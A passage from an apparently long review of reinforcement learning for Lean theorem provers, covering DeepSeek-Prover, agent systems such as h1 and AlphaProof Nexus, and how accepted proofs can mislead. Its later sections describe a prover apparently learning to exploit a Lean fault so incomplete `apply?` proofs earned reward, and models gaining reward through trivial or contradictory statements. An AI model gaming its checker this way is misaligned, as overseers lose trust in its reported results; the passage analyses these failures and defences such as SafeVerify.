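| ProofNet-test | 25,600 | 23.7% | 23.7% |

Xin, Ren and colleagues conclude that the training improved the model's fundamental ability. But it may only have made the model more likely to find proofs it could already find. In that case, the gain should shrink with more attempts, because the earlier model would eventually find the same proofs. On miniF2F, the gain grew with more attempts from 1.2 to 2.8 points, which supports their conclusion, although 2.8 points is only about seven problems. On ProofNet, it fell from 2.3 points to zero. The evidence for a new ability is therefore weaker than they suggest.

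### A search that rewards new proof states

V1.5 can also use more of Lean's output when it searches for a proof. If Lean rejects a proof, the system cuts the text at the first error and adds the states reached by the valid tactics to a tree. It then picks a state from the tree, and the model continues the proof from there with Lean's description of the open goals in its prompt.

Choosing a state is difficult because every attempt earns 0 until one succeeds and the search ends. The search algorithm, RMaxTS, replaces this reward with one for exploration. An attempt earns 1 if it adds at least one new state to the tree and 0 otherwise. Different tactics that lead to the same state share one place in the tree, so rewording an old step earns nothing.

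From state *s*, the search follows the option *a* with the highest value of

$$\frac{W_\gamma(s,a)}{N_\gamma(s,a)} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\sum_{b}N_\gamma(s,b)}{N_\gamma(s,a)}}$$

N counts the visits to an option and W adds up the rewards from those visits. The first term is therefore the rate at which the option has led to new states, and the second favours options the search has tried less. Each visit multiplies the weight of earlier results in both totals by γ = 0.99, so a result from 100 visits ago counts for 37% as much as a new one. Recent results get more weight because new states become harder to find as the tree grows.

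With 102,400 attempts per problem, V1.5 solved 60.2% of the miniF2F test problems without the search and 62.7% with it. Removing either the exploration reward or Lean's description of the open goals lowered the search's result to 61.1%. The difference between 60.2% and 62.7% is six problems out of 244. The exploration reward was used only to guide the search, not to train the model.

### V2: planning in ordinary language

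General-purpose models had become good at explaining how to solve a competition problem but still struggled to write complete Lean proofs. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, used one such model, DeepSeek-V3, only for the planning:

1. DeepSeek-V3 thinks through the theorem in ordinary language and then writes a proof sketch in Lean. The sketch lists the lemmas that the proof needs, with the placeholder `sorry` wherever a proof is missing.
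2. The system turns each gap into a theorem of its own, with the earlier lemmas as hypotheses.
3. A prover with 7 billion parameters tries to prove each of these theorems.
4. If it succeeds with all of them, the system puts their proofs into the sketch, which gives a complete proof of the original theorem.
5. The researchers attach DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to that proof and use the two together as a training example.

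DeepSeek kept only problems that the small prover couldn't solve in one piece. It used the resulting few hundred examples to start training DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to reason before writing a proof. V2 has 671 billion parameters and started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3.

Splitting a theorem into lemmas helps because Lean's verdict gives no credit for partial progress. Suppose a proof needs three lemmas, and the prover has an independent 10% chance of proving each. It has a 0.1% chance of proving all three in one attempt, so at least one of 32 attempts succeeds only about 3% of the time. If the prover works on one lemma at a time, at least one of 32 attempts at that lemma succeeds about 97% of the time. Ren and colleagues used the lemmas as extra problems in expert iteration, not in GRPO, but expert iteration also depends on some attempt succeeding.

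How much splitting a proof helps depends on the plan. The paper includes V2's work on a problem from the 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to prove that if p, q and r are whole numbers with 1 < p < q < r, and pqr − 1 is a multiple of (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1), then the three numbers are either 2, 4 and 8 or 3, 5 and 15.

V2's sketch has four lemmas. The first three state that p is at least 2, q at least 3 and r at least 4, which follows almost immediately from the order of the numbers. The fourth is the theorem itself, so the sketch leaves nearly all of the difficulty in that one lemma, which takes up several pages of the full Lean proof.

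### V2's reinforcement learning

The researchers then trained V2 by reinforcement learning with GRPO. At each step, the model wrote 32 attempted proofs for each of 256 problems. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose problems that were hard for the model but that it could already solve sometimes, for the same reason as in V1.5.

During training, the model's proofs often departed from the plans it had written just before them. Ren and colleagues therefore added a consistency reward early in training, which penalised a proof if it left out any of the planned lemmas. They report that this made the proofs more accurate, especially for theorems that need many steps.

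Lean itself doesn't impose this requirement, and it is a weak one. The lemmas only have to appear in the proof, so even the 1992 plan could satisfy it.

Neither reward checks the informal reasoning. In the 1992 example, the model factors an equation as (2q − 3)(2r − 3) = 23 when the correct version is (2q − 6)(2r − 6) = 22. The Lean proof handles that case differently, so the mistake doesn't affect the proof. But it would mislead someone who read the explanation to understand the proof, and neither reward directly discourages such mistakes.

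### Reasoning, model size and number of attempts

V2 can write a proof directly or reason first, depending on its prompt. Ren and colleagues also made a version with 7 billion parameters, which learned from the proofs that the large model wrote during its reinforcement learning and then went through the same stage itself. On the miniF2F test problems they scored:

| Attempts per problem | 7B, direct | 7B, reasoning first | 671B, direct | 671B, reasoning first |
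|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% | 58.6% | 59.5% | 61.9% |
| 32 | 68.0% | 75.6% | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 73.2% | 79.9% | 76.7% | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 75.0% | 82.0% | 78.3% | 88.9% |

V2's 88.9% was the best published result at the time, though later systems have passed it. Many of the test problems are fairly easy. V2 solved 128 of the 130 from a standard collection of school mathematics problems, but only 10 of the 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

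With 32 or more attempts per problem, the small model with reasoning beat the large one without it, so reasoning before writing the proof helped more than size did. Reasoning makes the output about nine times as long, so part of the gain could come from writing more. But the large model reached 82.4% with reasoning, using about 216,000 tokens per problem, and only 76.7% without it, using about 780,000 tokens over 1,024 attempts. The comparison is still somewhat biased towards reasoning, because the reinforcement learning focused on that mode.

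The larger model mainly saved attempts. With reasoning, it solved about as many problems in 32 attempts as the small one did in 8,192.

With 32 attempts, the small V2 model solved 75.6% of the benchmark, while V1.5, which is the same size, had solved 50.0% of a slightly different version. Several things changed between the two, including the plans from DeepSeek-V3, the proofs from the larger model and room for much longer outputs. The main results don't include V2's score before reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from Lean's reward. In V1.5, the reward added one to three points on miniF2F. V2's ability to plan came from a general-purpose model, so its scores are not good evidence of what a proof checker's reward can achieve alone.

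According to the published results, the large V2 model solved 49 of PutnamBench's 658 problems when it reasoned first, with 1,024 attempts at each, and 16 when it didn't. The small model did better without reasoning, solving 23 problems directly and 11 with reasoning. Its 23 included 13 that the large model had missed, which Ren and colleagues attribute to a skill the small model discovered through reinforcement learning, a way of using Mathlib's theorems about the sizes of sets. But one of their example proofs contains `apply?`, a command that makes Lean search for a theorem that might help, in place of a step of the argument. A fault in Lean reportedly let some incomplete V2 proofs pass, so the small model's extra solutions are doubtful.

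## Later systems: richer uses of the checker's feedback

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used only one bit of Lean's response to each proof, whether it was accepted or rejected. When Lean rejects a proof, it also gives the position of each error, a message describing it and the goals that remain open. It accepts individual lemmas even when the main proof in the file is unfinished. Since the spring of 2025, provers have used this information to train models, repair failed proofs and build long proofs out of lemmas. Over the same period, general-purpose models learned to use Lean as a tool, and by late 2026 they had overtaken most of the provers trained specifically for it.

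### Credit for correct steps in a failed proof

GRPO gives every token in a proof the same advantage, so if only the twentieth tactic is faulty, the nineteen sound ones before it count as bad too. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) used Lean's error reports to score each tactic separately. Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the first error and everything after it score −0.1. Later tactics count as wrong even if Lean finds no error in them, because the model wrote them after a failed step.

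The training adds this score to GRPO's usual advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic:

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} + \begin{cases}\varphi - \mathrm{mean}(r) & \text{if } t \text{ is the first token of a tactic}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here r is Lean's verdict on the whole proof, 1 or 0, and φ is the tactic's own score. The first token usually names the tactic, such as `intro` or `apply`, and so determines what kind of step follows. If Lean accepts 4 proofs out of 32, the advantages at these tokens are:

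| Position of the tactic | Verdict only | With the step score |
|---|---|---|
| In an accepted proof | +2.65 | +3.52 |
| In a rejected proof, before the first error | −0.38 | −0.55 |
| In a rejected proof, from the first error on | −0.38 | −0.60 |

A correct step in a failed proof therefore earns a slightly smaller penalty than a wrong one, but training still makes it less likely. On theorems that the model never proves, GRPO learns nothing, whereas this rule gives wrong steps −0.1 and correct ones −0.05. A step counts as correct if Lean can run it without an error, even if it doesn't help or leaves goals that can't be proved.

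Kim and Yun tested the rule on two models with 7 billion parameters, neither of which reasons before it writes a proof. One was STP-Lean, a prover that had practised on conjectures generated during its own training. The other was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 before its reinforcement learning, with further training on 500,000 proofs from the STP project. These are their scores with 64 attempts per problem:

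| Reward used in training | STP-Lean, miniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek, miniF2F | DeepSeek, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Verdict only (GRPO) | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Step scores only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

On miniF2F, STP-Lean scored 1.3 points higher with the step scores than with the verdict alone, a gain of about three problems out of 244. The DeepSeek model gained one problem. Repeated evaluations varied by about half a point, so only the STP-Lean gain is larger than that variation.

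Even that gain may have little to do with Lean's information about individual steps. In one variant, Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty, which discards the position of the error. STP-Lean still scored 58.7% on miniF2F, so more than half of the improvement over GRPO seems to come from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic. Kim and Yun call the distinction between sound and faulty steps essential because the variant did worse on ProofNet (18.1%). However, GRPO without any step scores matched the full method on that benchmark.

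The time limit on Lean also affected what the models learned. Kim and Yun allowed 15 seconds per proof. With a limit of 5 seconds, Lean finished checking too few valid proofs for the models to earn enough rewards, and the results were the worst of any setting. But limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30. Kim and Yun attribute this to a preference for short proofs.

### Error messages as material for repair

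People who write Lean proofs rarely get a long one right at the first attempt. They read the error, change a line and run Lean again. The models in DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, two systems from the same month that put long informal reasoning before the formal proof, had no chance to do this. Goedel-Prover-V2, which followed in August 2025, trained its model in self-correction, which means using Lean's messages about a failed proof to write a better one.

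By 2026 general-purpose models could do this without special training. Researchers could then keep the model fixed and vary how it received the feedback. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, did so with a simple agent, a program that runs a language model in a loop and lets it call tools. Their agent, h1, works as follows:

1. The model edits a file that contains the statement. Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns the errors and open goals.
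2. Between edits, the model can search Mathlib, look up definitions and test fragments of a proof.
3. When the model submits the file or runs out of turns, a separate checker confirms that the proof establishes the original statement without placeholders or extra axioms.
4. If the check fails, a second call to a language model summarises what the attempt proved and why it failed. The next round starts from the current file and that summary.

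An earlier agent, AxProverBase, also shows the model Lean's errors, but it has the model rewrite the whole proof each time. Moalla and colleagues ran AxProverBase and h1 with Gemini 3 Flash on 100 Putnam problems, with a budget of $20 for each. AxProverBase solved 18 and h1 solved 69.

Part of this gap comes from ordinary engineering. Of AxProverBase's failed compilations, 42.2% stopped at a faulty library import, which h1 prevents by setting the imports in advance. Rewriting is also expensive, because text a model writes can cost 100 times as much as text it rereads from a cache. Output made up 89% of the $17.39 AxProverBase spent per problem, compared with 34% of h1's $9.00.

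More feedback in the model's context isn't always better. When h1 summarised after every turn, it solved 50 of the 100 problems, compared with 72 when it summarised after ten turns and only 60 when it waited for 200, although rereading the longer record cost little. Better reasoning also reduced the need for feedback. With Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort, h1 solved 89 of the problems at $20.63 each. At high effort, it solved 99 at $5.34 each and ran Lean far less often.

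The agent also uses Lean's verdict to decide when to stop. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code solved 63 problems with its own tools and 73 with h1's instructions and Lean tools, while h1 solved 83. A rejection in h1 always starts another round until the money runs out, whereas in Claude Code the model can give up after a rejection or finish without asking for a check.

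### Lemmas that stay proved

A lemma that Lean has accepted stays proved even if the plan that called for it fails, so a system can store it and reuse it in a different plan without checking it again. This makes very long attempts practical. One of h1's successful attempts took 95 hours of active work, and another produced a proof of 7,124 lines.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover (2025) kept and reused proved lemmas in this way during long attempts. Its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, was still a specialised prover but was also trained to call tools. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that it solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam contest.

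Goedel-Architect, a 2026 system from some of the developers of Goedel-Prover-V2, organises the lemmas into a graph of their dependencies. Separate agents work on the lemmas, and the system can revise the graph up to 16 times. With the general-purpose model DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved 597 of PutnamBench's 672 problems in the best of four runs that started from proofs in ordinary language. With the same model, h1 solved 598 in one run without those proofs. Moalla and colleagues estimate that h1 cost $1.08 per problem and Goedel-Architect $1.47. h1 kept its lemmas only in the working file and the summaries. It solved 554 problems without the summaries, so they were valuable, but Goedel-Architect's graph seems to have added little that a simple record of progress couldn't supply.

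*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, in which many agents share lemmas. Each agent runs Gemini 3.1 Pro, which writes proof sketches with `sorry` in the gaps. The system identifies each gap by its exact goal and hypotheses and looks it up in a common store. If any agent has already settled the same goal, the system copies the result. Otherwise it passes the goal to AlphaProof, which looks for a proof or a disproof with a typical budget of 400 search passes. A disproof is also useful, because the agent then knows to abandon the lemma.

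The system also has to choose which unfinished sketch to develop next. Lean can't guide that choice, because a sketch one step from completion and a hopeless one both contain gaps. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore had a cheaper Gemini model rank the sketches, seven at a time, for plausibility, clarity and novelty. They converted the rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and favoured highly rated sketches while also giving some preference to those the agents had seldom tried.

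These rankings come from a learned judge, which can rate flawed sketches highly. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the top-rated sketches for problems that Nexus had failed to solve, and found that many put the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had done the same with its 1992 olympiad problem, and Nexus did it even when instructed not to. Other sketches relied on results that the model had invented but presented as known. None of these sketches could pass as a proof, because the final check rejects any file with a gap.

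### Lean as a tool for a general-purpose model

Harmonic's Aristotle (2025) combined planning with a prover that the company trained itself. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that Aristotle has formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents a rival system for formalising research papers. It reports that Aristotle failed on both test papers after tens of hours, while LeanMarathon formalised all seven target theorems. However, LeanMarathon's developers ran this comparison, and it used only two papers.

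AlphaProof Nexus gives better evidence about what the specialised prover contributes, because its developers also tested the system with parts removed. They first ran the full system on 353 open problems posed by Erdős and his collaborators, using formal versions from a public collection. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. Experts checked that the nine formal statements matched the original questions.

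The team also had Gemini formalise 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Before attempting a conjecture, Nexus had to prove that the formal definition produced the sequence's first few terms, which guards against some mistranslations. It proved 44 conjectures that people then judged to be correctly formalised and previously unproved.

Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing, not counting what the team spent on the 344 problems Nexus didn't solve.

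Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested simpler versions of the system on the nine solved problems. The basic version runs Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop with Lean, without AlphaProof, the shared store or the rankings. It solved all nine problems with 100 attempts at each. AlphaProof by itself solved none, and the basic version also solved none when it used either of two smaller Gemini models.

So for these nine problems, a strong general-purpose model with access to Lean was enough, and the trained prover mainly affected the cost. Tsoukalas and colleagues plot costs for six of the problems. Adding AlphaProof made the basic loop more efficient on two of them and changed little on the other four. On two problems, the full system was two to five times cheaper than the versions without rankings, but it was about half as cost-efficient on the rest.

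The comparison has two limitations. AlphaProof ran in its quick search mode, without the test-time training that produced its olympiad results, so its score of zero probably understates what it can do. The basic loop attempted only problems that the full system had already solved, so its success rate on the original 353 is unknown.

Moalla and colleagues later ran h1 with the same Gemini model on the six problems. On five of them, a single long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average of $121 per success, compared with 76% at $317 for the full Nexus system. The sixth problem asks about the numbers formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. Full Nexus could solve it, but all sixteen of h1's attempts ended with Lean running out of time.

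### PutnamBench, 2025 to late 2026

PutnamBench shows how quickly the results improved. Its maintainers revised it during this period, which slightly changed the number of problems. Aleph Prover is from the company Logical Intelligence. The costs are per problem.

| Date | System | Solved | Attempts or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 49 of 658 | 1,024 attempts |
| 30 November 2025 | Aleph Prover | 500 of 660 | – |
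| 22 December 2025 | Aleph Prover | 637 of 672 | – |
| 6 January 2026 | Aleph Prover | 668 of 672 | – |
| July 2026 | Goedel-Architect, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 642 of 672 | $5.80 |
| 25 August 2026 | Aleph Prover | 672 of 672 | about $74 |
| October 2026 | h1 with GPT-5.5, one run | 670 of 672 | – |
| October 2026 | h1 with GPT-5.5, extra attempts at the last two | 672 of 672 | about $17.86 |

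Aleph Prover and h1 now share first place, having solved every problem, and Moalla and colleagues regard the benchmark as mainly a test of efficiency. They leave out miniF2F because current models solve nearly all of it. The costs of $74 and $17.86 are their own estimates, and they have a stake in the comparison.

Models may also have seen solutions to old Putnam problems in training, so new contests are a better test. GPT-5.2 in h1 solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, one more than Seed-Prover 1.5, for $565 in total. Numina-Lean-Agent had also solved all 12, but its developers designed a special procedure for the hardest problem, with a budget of $1,000. GPT-5.2 in h1 solved that problem for $81.52. GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 proved all six formal statements from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad at about $8 each. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof had proved three, after two to three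 days of training on each.

Harder benchmarks still leave room for improvement. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved 90 of the 100 problems in FATE-X, 78 of 100 research conjectures with known proofs in ordinary language, and 14 of 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, another set at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. It also settled eight of 236 statements listed as open.

### How far the specialised prover has given way

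General-purpose models now get the best results on most of these tests, and even a cheap one can match a prover trained for Lean. AlphaProof solved 50 of the 100 research conjectures with known proofs. DeepSeek V4 Flash in h1 solved as many with an estimated spending limit of under $0.30 per problem, and 64 with a limit of $4.89. On FATE-X, the same model solved 43 problems, while Mistral's specialised prover, Leanstral 1.5, solved 34. Aarhus University, where one co-author of the Nexus paper works, also says the strongest current systems are typically agents built on leading general-purpose models.

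These comparisons show which systems perform best, but they don't show that training on Lean's verdicts has stopped being useful. Moalla and colleagues took the specialised provers' scores from publications, so the systems differ in age, size and computing budget as well as in training. Their matched comparisons vary the program around a fixed model. To measure the value of the training, researchers would have to train one general-purpose model further with Lean and compare it with the original at equal cost, as Kim and Yun did on a small scale with 7-billion-parameter provers.

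Lean certifies a proof from GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way as one from AlphaProof, and readers can rely on both equally. But the move to general-purpose models makes it harder to tell where the capability came from. AlphaProof's developers published how much computing power they used for learning from Lean. Moalla and colleagues describe most leading general-purpose models as black boxes, so a developer could have trained one on Lean proofs, or rewarded it with Lean's verdicts, and outsiders could not measure how much that contributed.

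## Failures: proofs that pass without settling the intended question

A reader doesn't need to trust whoever wrote a proof to rely on Lean's verdict, but a reported success can still mislead in four ways. The formal statement may differ from what its author meant. The software around the kernel may report success for a proof that the kernel never checked. The proof may depend on an unfinished step or an extra axiom, or the kernel may have a bug.

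### Statements that are false, trivial or contradictory

Suppose an exercise gives a function f with x · f(x) = 1 for every non-zero real number x, and asks for a proof that f(2) = 1/2. A translator who forgets the words "non-zero" writes a condition that also covers x = 0, where it amounts to 0 = 1. No function meets that condition. The theorem is now vacuously true, meaning that it holds for every function of this kind only because there are none, and Lean will accept any conclusion at all:

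```lean
theorem f_two (f : ℝ → ℝ) (h : ∀ x : ℝ, x * f x = 1) : f 2 = 7 := by
  have h0 := h 0
  simp at h0
```

The line `have h0 := h 0` applies the hypothesis `h` to zero. The simplifier then reduces 0 · f(0) = 1 to 0 = 1, a contradiction that completes the proof. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, which needs no unusual axioms. Only someone who compares the formal statement with the exercise will notice the missing condition.

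Some of Lean's conventions make these slips more likely. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a number divided by zero is zero. The formula (a − b) + b = a is therefore false for natural numbers, because the left side is 5 when a is 3 and b is 5. False statements lower a prover's score because they can't be proved, but statements that are trivial or have contradictory assumptions raise it.

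Few people have measured how common these mistakes are, and the rate depends heavily on who wrote the statements. AlphaProof's translator got 40% of its IMO test problems wrong, and at least 20% of DeepSeek-Prover's training statements were wrong even after filtering. Handwritten benchmarks contain fewer mistakes. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, compared the 49 statements that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved with the original problems and found that two contained mistakes that made them much easier, as he reported in the thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* on the Lean community's forum. After he corrected them, the model's score fell to 47 of 657, and Lin et al. cite 47 as the previous record in *Goedel-Prover-V2*.

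The rate of two in 49, about 4%, covers only solved problems, which can't include false statements. Joseph Myers, who had judged AlphaProof's olympiad solutions, wrote in the same thread that 10% would be a fairly good rate for a benchmark unless its makers had also formalised a solution to every problem.

Some published benchmarks have also contained contradictory statements. DeepSeek's revised paper includes one from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, which V2 proved by exploiting an inconsistency in the hypotheses. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) described false and vacuous problems in ProverBench, which DeepSeek had released alongside V2, and in the version of miniF2F then used for most record scores. Several versions of miniF2F were in circulation, each with different corrections, so a team could raise its score by switching to a version with fewer false statements.

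### Success messages for proofs the kernel never checked

Within a day of DeepSeek releasing its V2 paper, a reader on the forum noticed that both of the small model's example proofs left the hard step to Lean's search command, `apply?`. Other participants then worked out how such proofs could pass.

When `apply?` cannot finish a goal, it lists suggestions and fills the gap with the placeholder `sorry`. Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete. But Ren and colleagues used Lean 4.9.0, where a certain kind of type mismatch in the same proof could suppress the warning and any later errors. When this happened, the kernel never accepted the theorem, and Lean did not add it to its list of proved results.

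Huajian Xin, who worked on the earlier versions of DeepSeek-Prover, confirmed in the thread that V1.5 judged proofs by the messages Lean printed. He expected V2 did the same. If so, a proof that produced no errors or warnings earned the full reward.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) counts at least three of these proofs, one for a miniF2F problem and two for PutnamBench problems. The developer of SafeVerify, a program that checks finished Lean proofs, ran it on all of DeepSeek's published miniF2F solutions, and only the known faulty one failed. That proof was for a problem in the validation set, so it does not affect the 88.9% score on the test set. All 49 proofs behind the large model's PutnamBench score also passed SafeVerify, and the score was reduced to 47 for reasons unrelated to this fault.

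The small model's reported 23 PutnamBench solutions are an overcount. In the summer of 2025 Ren and colleagues revised their paper and acknowledged that this model had used the fault to pass several of the problems. They wrote that the large model's outputs don't show the same behaviour, but they also removed one miniF2F problem from its total, and the faulty proof is no longer among the published solutions. The SafeVerify developer took this as a sign that the large model had written that proof.

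*LeanTree* (2025) suggests that training taught the model to use this fault, and that this may explain why the small model beat the large one on some problems. Xin had seen no use of `apply?` in V1.5's proofs, and DeepSeek's paper reported that the small V2 model often used the theorems about sizes of sets that helped trigger the fault. But Rute wondered why a model that had learned to close any goal would do so this rarely. Another participant replied that training might not have lasted long enough for the habit to become common. Chance could also explain some cases, because a model with 1,024 attempts at a problem needs to hit the fault only once. Comparing how often these proofs appeared before and after reinforcement learning would help settle whether training was the cause.

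### Unfinished steps and extra axioms

Lean's kernel can also accept a proof with a gap in it, because Lean fills the gap with `sorryAx`, an axiom that proves any statement.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes the small V2 model's proof of a 1997 Putnam problem. The model had written a series of tactics for Lean to try in turn, with `apply?` as the last resort. The checking server scanned the text for `sorry`, didn't find it and passed the proof. But the proof's list of axioms included `sorryAx`, and when the researchers deleted `apply?`, the proof no longer compiled. They attribute this to the same fault in Lean 4.9.0, although here Lean did register the theorem, so the list could expose the gap.

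Other axioms have a legitimate use but require the reader to trust more. The tactic `native_decide` proves a claim by running compiled code and adds an axiom stating that the result is correct. The reader then has to trust Lean's compiler, which is far larger than the kernel.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an invalid proof that Lean marked as correct. The security company was using GPT-5.6 to review code when it found a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. It used the disagreement to prove a contradiction, and from that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The fault affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers finished fixing it five days after the report. Listing the proof's axioms would have shown the three common ones and a fourth, from `native_decide`.

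### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel bug would be more serious, because a false theorem could pass with only the standard axioms and an ordinary-looking statement. Neither of the Lean faults above was a kernel bug. Trail of Bits states that its discovery does not affect the kernel's soundness. Rute first described the DeepSeek fault as a soundness bug, but withdrew the term after the mathematician Patrick Massot objected that it refers only to the kernel.

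Two incidents are too few to show how rare kernel bugs are. They fit the reason for having a small kernel, since most of Lean's code lies outside it, including the tactics, the compiler and the software that prints messages. To guard against a kernel bug, people can check the same proof with a second, independently written kernel, which is unlikely to have the same bug. Several such checkers exist, including those that the Lean Kernel Arena times on Mathlib, and Trail of Bits calls for more work on them.

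### What each defence catches

A prover that can write its own definitions could also change what the statement means. One forum participant demonstrated this by redefining the notation for square roots so that √2 meant 2, and then proving √2 = 2. SafeVerify rejected the proof. It compares each theorem with a reference file that the prover can't alter. The comparison happens after Lean has translated both into the kernel's language, where the redefined symbol no longer looks like a square root.

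| Defence | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a fixed statement | Changes that the prover made to the statement; theorems that Lean never registered | A reference statement that was wrong from the start |
| Axiom audit | Placeholders, invented axioms and reliance on compiled code | Wrong statements; kernel bugs |
| Replay in a separate kernel | Proofs that the original software never checked properly; kernel bugs, if the second kernel is an independent program | Wrong statements; theorems missing from the file |
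| People reading the statement | False, trivial, contradictory or unfaithful statements | Faults in the proof or the software; subtle errors in long definitions |

These defences work best together. Rute went through the usual checks and concluded that compiling the proofs would not have exposed the DeepSeek fault. Replay alone would also have missed it, because the file contained no theorem to replay. Asking Lean for the theorem's axioms would have revealed it, but only because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed.

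The axiom list itself has been unreliable. Thomas Zhu, another participant, found that Lean 4.19.0 could report that a theorem used no axioms even though the kernel had never accepted the theorem. Lean did print an error, so he recommended checking for errors as well as axioms. The Lean community has since released comparator, a tool that allows only a conservative set of axioms and forbids tactics such as `native_decide`.

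Programs can help people check statements too. Rute recommended searching for contradictions and disproofs, as DeepSeek had done with its training statements, and suggested that benchmark authors privately write proofs of their trickier problems. *ProofGate* combines an axiom check and a list of banned tactics with a search for counterexamples and a learned score for how well the statement matches the original problem. Jiang and colleagues caution that such a score may save reviewers time but doesn't establish that the statement and the problem have the same meaning. Someone who understands the original question still has to read the statement, because it can be consistent, true and hard to prove and still be about something else.

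### What training needs and what oversight needs

Training a prover and checking its work both require a proof checker that gives correct verdicts. Whether the formal statement matches the original problem matters much more for checking the work than for training. Hubert and colleagues point out that a translated statement is a valid problem for AlphaProof however badly it matches the original, because the system can still try to prove or disprove it.

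By the end of AlphaProof's main training, only a fraction of its translated statements remained undecided. Throughout that training, the system kept improving on benchmark problems that people had formalised by hand. Practice on unreliable translations therefore made it better at proving reliable ones, though more faithful translations might have helped further.

Oversight has a stricter requirement, because a formal proof helps a person find out whether a claim is true only if the statement it proves implies that claim.

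The risk that an accepted proof doesn't answer the intended question is greatest on hard problems, because a prover will fail on many of the faithful statements but solve the ones that a mistake has made easier. Suppose 90 statements out of 100 are faithful, 10 are contradictory, and the prover finds every contradiction. If it can solve 20% of the faithful statements, Lean accepts 28 proofs, of which 10 (36%) don't answer the intended question. If it can solve 90% of them, Lean accepts 91 proofs, and the same 10 make up only 11%. So an unexpected success on an open problem calls for an especially careful reading of the statement, and the experts' check of the nine Erdős statements that AlphaProof Nexus had solved was an essential part of the result.

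Stricter proof checking therefore helps both capability and oversight, while better ways to confirm that a formal statement matches the intended question mainly help oversight. Work on confirming that match is thus more likely to advance oversight relative to capability. Some of it will still improve capability, because a better tool for translating questions into formal statements also produces better training problems.

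### When bad statements also damage training

AlphaProof could disprove false statements as well as prove true ones during training, and it had no control over which statements it received. Bad statements can do more harm when training lacks these conditions.

For a system that only tries to prove theorems, false statements waste computing time, but they don't teach the model anything wrong.

Contradictory and trivial statements are worse because they do earn rewards. A model that often meets contradictory hypotheses practices finding contradictions instead of the mathematics its developers intended. DeepSeek's first prover learned more from proofs of highly graded statements than from the same amount of data on poorly graded ones, which is some evidence that trivial statements teach less. The grades measured how worthwhile a statement was, not how closely it matched its source, so a mistranslation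 that poses a good problem may be better practice than a faithful version of a dull exercise.

When the model writes the formal statement itself, training depends on that statement matching the original question. Suppose a model has to translate a question into Lean and then prove its translation, with Lean's verdict as the only reward. The easiest way to earn the reward is to write a trivial statement and prove it, so training will favour models that do this. A developer who wants the model to answer the original question therefore needs a faithful translation as much as an overseer does.

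Bad benchmark statements can also mislead developers about which training methods work. Myers thought false statements probably mattered little when a model had solved 49 of PutnamBench's 657 problems. They matter more when models solve 80% or 90% of a benchmark, because many of the remaining problems may then be false statements.

The other half of the asymmetry, that a reward needs a sound checker, also needs qualification. Training can succeed despite an occasional wrong verdict. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 set a record that held up, apart from the two easy statements, although its reward probably had a flaw. But training also makes flaws more likely to matter. The SafeVerify developer expected every prover trained this way to use any flaw it found, and warned that an axiom list might not reveal the next one. He advised developers to use the safest checks during training, even if they were slower,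 because a flaw is harder to correct afterward. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* also recommends the strictest possible verification in reward signals.

Checking a proof with several kernels is harder to do in training than in oversight. A person who depends on one important proof can spend hours checking it, but a training run may have to check millions. Kim and Yun gave Lean only 15 seconds per proof.

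## Does the skill carry over? Experiments and the record of general-purpose models

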